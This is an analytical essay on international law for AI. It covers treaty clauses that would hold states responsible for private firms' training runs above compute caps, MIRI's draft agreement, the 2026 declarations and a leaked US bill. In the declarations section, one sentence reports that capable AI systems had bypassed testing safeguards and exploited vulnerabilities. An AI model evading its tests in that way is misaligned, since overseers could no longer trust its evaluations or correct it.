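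Better drafting would help less against a state powerful enough to ignore a judgment. When Nicaragua sued over American support for the contras, the United States stopped participating after losing on jurisdiction in 1984, and then withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. It lost on the merits in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government. This is a bad precedent for a treaty whose most important parties would be the United States and China. Even if such a state paid, an award on the scale of Uganda's $325 million could be small compared with the value of a leading model.

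Powerful states have sometimes paid. Britain had the world's strongest navy when it paid for the damage the *Alabama* caused, and the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed for its fallen satellite. Both had accepted specific rules on the subject beforehand and had reasons to want good relations with the claimant. The sums were modest for governments of their size, so these cases are weak evidence of whether a state would give up an advantage it considered vital.

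The law would probably deter a powerful State A mainly through other governments' responses to a breach. If State A's companies depended on chip-making equipment from State B, a lawful suspension of deliveries could harm State A more than any award. A finding of breach would help State B persuade other supplier states to join in, though it is uncertain whether states that were not injured themselves could lawfully break their own agreements with State A. If State A made all its own chips and equipment, State B would have much less to threaten it with.

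## What an AI treaty could make states answerable for

Researchers have been drafting AI treaties since 2023. They have worked out thresholds, chip registers and inspections in some detail, but have written much less about what a government owes the other parties when one of its companies breaks the treaty's limits.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft treaty, in fifteen articles. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to build AI far smarter than people. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same cap as in the over-limit run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need a report beforehand and written approval from American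 and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Several of the draft's duties concern private firms:

- Under Article I, each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction.
- Under Article IV, each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits, and must halt and report any such run it discovers.
- Under Article V, each party "ensures" that every cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) is in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.
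- Under Article IX, each party gives a domestic agency the power to penalise forbidden research, and passes any laws the agency needs.

State A would clearly break Article IV if it licensed Firm F's run of 3 × 10^25 operations, and probably also if it knew about the run and did not stop it. But if Firm F hid the run from a competent regulator, State A has not "permitted" it in the ordinary sense. State B would then rely on Article I. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be aiming at superintelligence, so Firm F's run would be development that State A had to prevent. Even then, a tribunal might read "prevents" as requiring State A only to make proper efforts to prevent it, as the International Court of Justice did in *Bosnian Genocide*.

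Article IX requires penalties for forbidden research, such as work on more efficient training methods, but the draft does not expressly require penalties for an oversized training run. This looks like an oversight, since Article IV requires each party to ban such runs.

The draft has no clause on attributing a firm's conduct to a party or on compensation between parties, so the general rules would govern both. It also gives no court jurisdiction. Complaints go to an Executive Council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. If State A were either of them, it could block a finding against itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version for general readers on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a fifteen-member council that decides mostly by majority, so State A could be outvoted. Its drafters say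 they are "not well-versed in international law".

The draft departs furthest from the general rules in Article XII. If there is credible evidence that a state "or other actor" is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, any party may take "Protective Actions". These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Because the draft presumes the worst about unauthorised runs, Firm F's run could expose State A to an attack even if State A had supervised the firm well and broken no obligation. The ordinary rules on countermeasures would forbid such an attack.

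The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter to justify force. But that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is hard to describe as an armed attack. Article XII might work as advance consent between the parties, though lawyers dispute whether a state can consent to force in this way. States outside the agreement have not consented, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

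### A threshold for oversight

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a threshold that triggers oversight rather than a ban. Government AI safety institutes would set the threshold, test models above it during development and decide whether the risks were acceptable. If an institute found the risks unacceptable, states "should ensure" that development pauses. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management.

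Firm F's run is larger than every numerical threshold that Scholefield and colleagues found in other treaty proposals. Most of these thresholds fall between 10^21 and 10^25 operations, and one proposal would ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25. But under the treaty they propose themselves, the run would be lawful if the institutes had tested the model and let the firm continue.

States would "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions". This wording only makes enforcement the states' job, and a tribunal would be unlikely to conclude from it that Firm F's run was State A's own act. The general rules of state responsibility would help State B more, because a government safety institute is a state organ. If State A's institute carelessly approved a dangerous model, State A would answer for that. It would also answer for private auditors if its law gave them public powers. If State A's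 institute had relied on tests by State C's institute, the two governments would probably blame each other.

### Certifying countries

An earlier plan, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), largely avoids the question of breach. It proposes an international organisation that would certify countries that had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the firms. Participating countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling chips to those countries.

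Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can bar airlines from operating in the United States if their home country does not.

Under this plan, State A could lose its certificate for having no inspectors, without anyone having to prove what its officials knew about Firm F. It could lose the certificate before any firm exceeded the cap, whereas it would breach an ordinary duty of prevention only once a firm had done so. However, if State A had been careful, it might face no consequences for a single well-hidden run.

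Trager and colleagues note that the plan does not require a treaty to grant special powers, because each country would enforce the standards through its own trade rules. Without a treaty, though, a country that supervised its firms badly would not have broken a promise to anyone. State B could close its market, but would have no claim to compensation or to the deletion of the model, and it might have to defend its import ban under trade law. The threat of lost trade is weakest against a country with a very large market of its own, such as the United States or China. The plan also leaves out military AI.

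### The declarations of 2026

No government has adopted any of these drafts. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on limits for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, now reports over 300 supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. With less than four weeks of the year left, governments have issued several declarations but reached no binding agreement.

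The most specific declaration is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the European Commission signed it, along with leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign it.

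The signatories want companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider creating a body that would set standards and verify compliance. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed such calls but wanted "practical solutions" (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

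The September call creates no legal duty. A text is a treaty if the states that agree to it intend to take on legal obligations, whatever they call it. The call's signatories urge companies to test their models and UN members to consider a new institution, but they do not commit themselves to pass a law or stop a training run.

The same is true of the Paris Call of 9 November. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories "reaffirm" a shared interest and common responsibility in building AI that is safe and widely available. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as a *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which refers to the benefits of AI for "our nations". Company signatures would not make it more binding, because a private firm cannot create treaty obligations for its government.

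Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 normally issues political declarations, so the compact would not bind governments either unless they wrote it as a treaty.

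Such texts can still have some legal effect. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. If State A's president publicly promised that no company in the country would exceed 10^24 operations, State B could argue that this too was binding. The promise would have to be clear and intended as a legal commitment. None of these declarations contains such a promise.

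Declarations can also be evidence of what a government knew. According to the September call, capable AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. A government that signed the call can hardly claim later that it had no reason to expect such behaviour from a model built by one of its companies.

### Five possible clauses

Negotiators who wanted a binding rule on private training runs could choose from at least five clauses. The table applies each clause to Firm F's completed run in two cases: one where State A never checked what its firms were doing, and one where its regulator was careful but Firm F deceived it. The fourth and fifth clauses assume that the treaty also contains the cap in the first.

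| Option | Sample clause | State A never checked | Firm F deceived a careful regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence about firms | No party shall conduct a training run above 10^24 operations. | Probably no breach | No breach |
| Duty to legislate | Within one year, each party shall make it an offence for anyone in its territory, or any of its companies elsewhere, to conduct a training run above 10^24 operations, and shall enforce that law. | Breach | No breach |
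| Duty to ensure, with minimum measures | Each party shall take all appropriate measures to ensure that nobody under its jurisdiction conducts a training run above 10^24 operations, including at least permits for runs above 10^23, continuous measurement, and a regulator able to halt a run immediately. | Breach | No breach |
| Attribution | A training run by a company that a party has licensed, or should have licensed under this treaty, is an act of that party. | Breach | Breach |
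| Payment without fault | Each party shall compensate other parties for damage from any model that a person under its jurisdiction trained with more than 10^24 operations, whether or not the party was at fault. | Payment if the model causes damage | Payment if the model causes damage |

### Silence

If the treaty does not mention firms, State B's best argument is that the cap must include a duty to supervise them. Courts interpret treaties in light of their purpose, and a cap that applied only to government laboratories would achieve little when companies train most of the largest models. State A would answer that negotiators have known for decades how to require states to control private conduct, as they did in the chemical and biological weapons treaties, and chose not to do so here. State A's argument is stronger, though a tribunal might be reluctant to adopt a reading that makes the treaty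 nearly useless.

If a treaty does not address private firms, governments have an incentive to keep AI development private. State A could close its own laboratory and buy models from Firm F without being responsible for the firm's runs above the cap, as long as it did not order or control them. It would also have little reason to find out how large those runs were, because that knowledge might support a claim against it under the general duty not to knowingly allow harmful use of its territory.

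The clause would also treat countries unequally. A country that trained its models in government laboratories would have to stop at 10^24 operations, while one that relied on companies could continue. Governments with strong private AI industries would find it easy to sign. A government with a large state laboratory would probably refuse, and countries with no AI companies would be supporting a treaty that hardly protected them.

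### A duty to legislate

A duty to pass laws would probably attract the most signatures, because governments already accept such duties in other treaties and each would control its own enforcement.

Its main weakness is that a government can pass a good law and then neglect it. The sample clause requires enforcement, but State B would have to show that State A's efforts were inadequate. State A would have some reason not to look for violations, because finding them could lead to an embarrassing record of failed prosecutions. Resolution 1540 shows how long such a gap can last when the monitoring body cannot rule on compliance.

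Even passing the law can take longer than a treaty allows. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for restricting private industry. Congress passed that law in October 1998, about eighteen months after the convention took effect for the United States, and an AI company could train several models in that time.

A changing cap makes this harder. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that regulators might have to revise thresholds every couple of months to keep up with better training methods. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately lower the cap for thirty days if delay would be dangerous. A parliament cannot amend a criminal law that quickly. It could instead forbid training runs above whatever cap the treaty currently sets, but some constitutions may not allow an international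 body to redefine a crime.

Governments that want no limits on their companies would refuse even this clause. Some federal governments might also hesitate if their constitutions leave part of the regulation of industry to the regions.

### A duty to ensure, with minimum measures

A list of minimum measures makes a breach easier to prove. State B would only have to show that State A had not measured Firm F's computation continuously, without having to persuade a tribunal that a reasonable government would have done so. Even if State A had done everything on the list, State B could still argue that a particular danger called for more, because the treaty requires "at least" those measures.

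The words "take all appropriate measures" also make clear that "ensure" is not a guarantee here, so State A would not be in breach if Firm F deceived a regulator that had done its job.

This clause gives State A good reasons to watch its companies. If it doesn't monitor them, it has already breached the duty to measure. If it discovers a violation, it can improve its position by stopping the run and punishing the firm. State A also has no particular reason to nationalise Firm F, because careful supervision protects the state whoever owns the company.

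However, regulators might follow the list instead of using their judgement. A regulator might install the required meters but not ask why two supposedly unrelated projects employed the same engineers. The list would also become outdated, as firms might find ways to spread training across many small sites or get better models from less computation. The parties would therefore need a quick way to add new measures.

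Cost matters most for small countries that host a few large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest that their proposed organisation could monitor firms directly for governments that want it to. A small country could then meet the duty without hiring a team of specialists, although it would still have to give the foreign monitors access and act on what they found.

The companies would probably resist a fixed list. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that in September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic were arguing for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. Their argument is reasonable, since their engineers often know better than officials which safeguards work, but it is weaker for counting operations and halting a training run than for judging whether a finished model is safe.

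Security agencies would be harder to satisfy, because outside inspectors might learn what a military data centre was doing. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Even so, the United States and China might each refuse the clause unless it trusted the measurements from the other's data centres. Countries that attract data centres by promising light regulation would have a commercial reason to refuse it.

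### Attribution of licensed firms' runs

Under an attribution clause, if Firm F exceeds the cap, State A is treated as having exceeded it. State B does not have to prove that State A controlled the firm, knew about the breach or was careless, and State A cannot defend itself by showing that the firm deceived its inspectors. The traditional reading of the Outer Space Treaty produces a similar result for private companies in space.

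If the clause covered only licensed firms, State A could avoid responsibility by abolishing licences. The words "or should have licensed" prevent that.

If State A had to answer for each of Firm F's runs as if it had conducted them itself, it would have strong reason to supervise its companies closely. It might even nationalise them so that its own officials could decide how large the runs were. Some people would welcome public control of such a powerful technology, but others would fear that governments would use it for surveillance or war. A treaty meant to slow the race could end up putting every large AI project under state control.

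Attribution also gives State A a reason to conceal a violation, because exposing Firm F and prosecuting its managers would reveal the state's own breach, whereas under a duty of effort those steps would help show that it had complied. State A might prefer to settle the matter quietly and let the firm keep the model. The treaty could reduce this temptation by setting milder consequences for a party that promptly stopped and reported a run.

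A single dishonest company could also endanger the whole treaty, because the other parties could more easily treat its training run as a material breach and suspend the cap. Negotiators could prevent this by allowing suspension only if the company's government had known of the run or failed to act once it found out.

If people in State B sued Firm F, the firm could argue that its run was an act of State A and claim a foreign state's immunity from State B's courts. The argument would probably fail because immunity has separate rules, but the drafters could rule it out by stating that attribution applies only to claims between the parties to the treaty.

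Governments with many AI companies would be the most likely to refuse responsibility for them. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations each by mid-2025. States accepted responsibility for private activity in space when hardly any companies could get there, but the United States and China would be accepting it for industries that already exist. They might agree if the cap were much higher, so that each government had only a few firms to watch.

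### Payment without fault

Under the fifth clause, State A would have to pay if Firm F's over-limit model damaged State B, as a launching state has to pay when its satellite causes damage on the ground. State A would owe the same amount however careful its government had been.

Since the over-limit run itself damages nobody, the negotiators could add a fixed charge for each violation. If chips like Firm F's rent for $2 an hour each, running 10,000 of them for 87 days would cost about $42 million. A $100 million charge would more than triple the cost of the run, but Firm F might gladly pay it for a model that could earn billions. If State A simply passed the charge on to its companies, any company willing to pay could exceed the cap.

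To discourage violations, the sum owed would have to depend on what the firm gained, and the firm would also have to lose the model. The general rules do not allow reparation to punish a state, but the parties can agree to a fixed charge in their treaty.

A clause requiring State A to pay compensation for damage would encourage it to make its companies buy insurance, and an insurer with money at risk might inspect them more thoroughly than an underfunded regulator would. But no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions, and State A might be unable to pay for it either. The clause would work best for serious but limited harm, such as an attack that closed several hospitals for a week.

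State B would still have to prove that Firm F's model had caused the damage. State A would therefore have a reason not to collect or share evidence of how people used the model. The treaty could require companies to keep records of this use, and could provide for a presumption that the model caused the damage if State A failed to produce them.

Finance ministries would dislike unlimited liability, especially in small countries that host large data centres for foreign firms. Governments that encourage companies to publish their models' weights would also object, because they might have to pay for harm that strangers cause with a model years later. Capping payments would bring more countries into the treaty but leave victims of the worst accidents without full compensation.

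### Whether Anthropic's bill would be enough

An American draft law shows how the duty to legislate and the duty to ensure would work in practice. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the American developer Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators who test models would not need a licence, and the bill would override some US state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

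This bill was not written to implement a treaty, and it would not meet a duty to ban runs above 10^24 operations. Suppose the United States had joined a treaty with that duty, and Congress added the ban to the bill with heavy penalties but left the rest unchanged.

The United States would have passed the required law, so only enforcement would remain in question under the second clause. The government could prosecute Firm F after the run, and a tribunal might accept that as enforcement, since states enforce many laws by punishing offenders afterwards. But the government could not stop the run merely because it was illegal. It would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and it might have no evidence of that from a half-trained model on isolated computers. A power to block "a model" might also not cover one that was still in training.

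Other parties would object that they had agreed to ban runs of that size, however dangerous the particular model was. If American officials knew that Firm F had passed the cap but could not stop the run, and it continued for twelve more weeks, State B would have a strong claim that the United States was not enforcing its ban. The United States could not use the limits in its own statute as a defense.

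The bill would clearly fall short of the third clause, which requires a regulator able to halt a run immediately. The bill would also need permits and continuous measurement. Tests by private evaluators could be useful, but they would not replace these measures, and without a licensing system the government would be less sure that the evaluators were competent and independent. If the bill overrode state laws requiring companies to report risks, the federal government might have to replace those requirements to meet its duty.

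The main difficulty in stopping a training run through the courts is what the government would have to prove. Congress could let a judge halt a run on reasonable evidence that it had exceeded, or was about to exceed, the treaty cap. Meter readings could provide that evidence, so the government would not need to predict what the model might do. The court's role is a smaller problem, because American judges can issue emergency orders within hours, and a firm should be able to challenge an official who wrongly stops a project worth millions of dollars.

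Even this might be too slow for Firm F, whose run passes the cap before the end of the third day. A permit system would help more because the firm would need permission before it started. If the regulator refused, Firm F could go to court, but it could not start the run while the judge was deciding.
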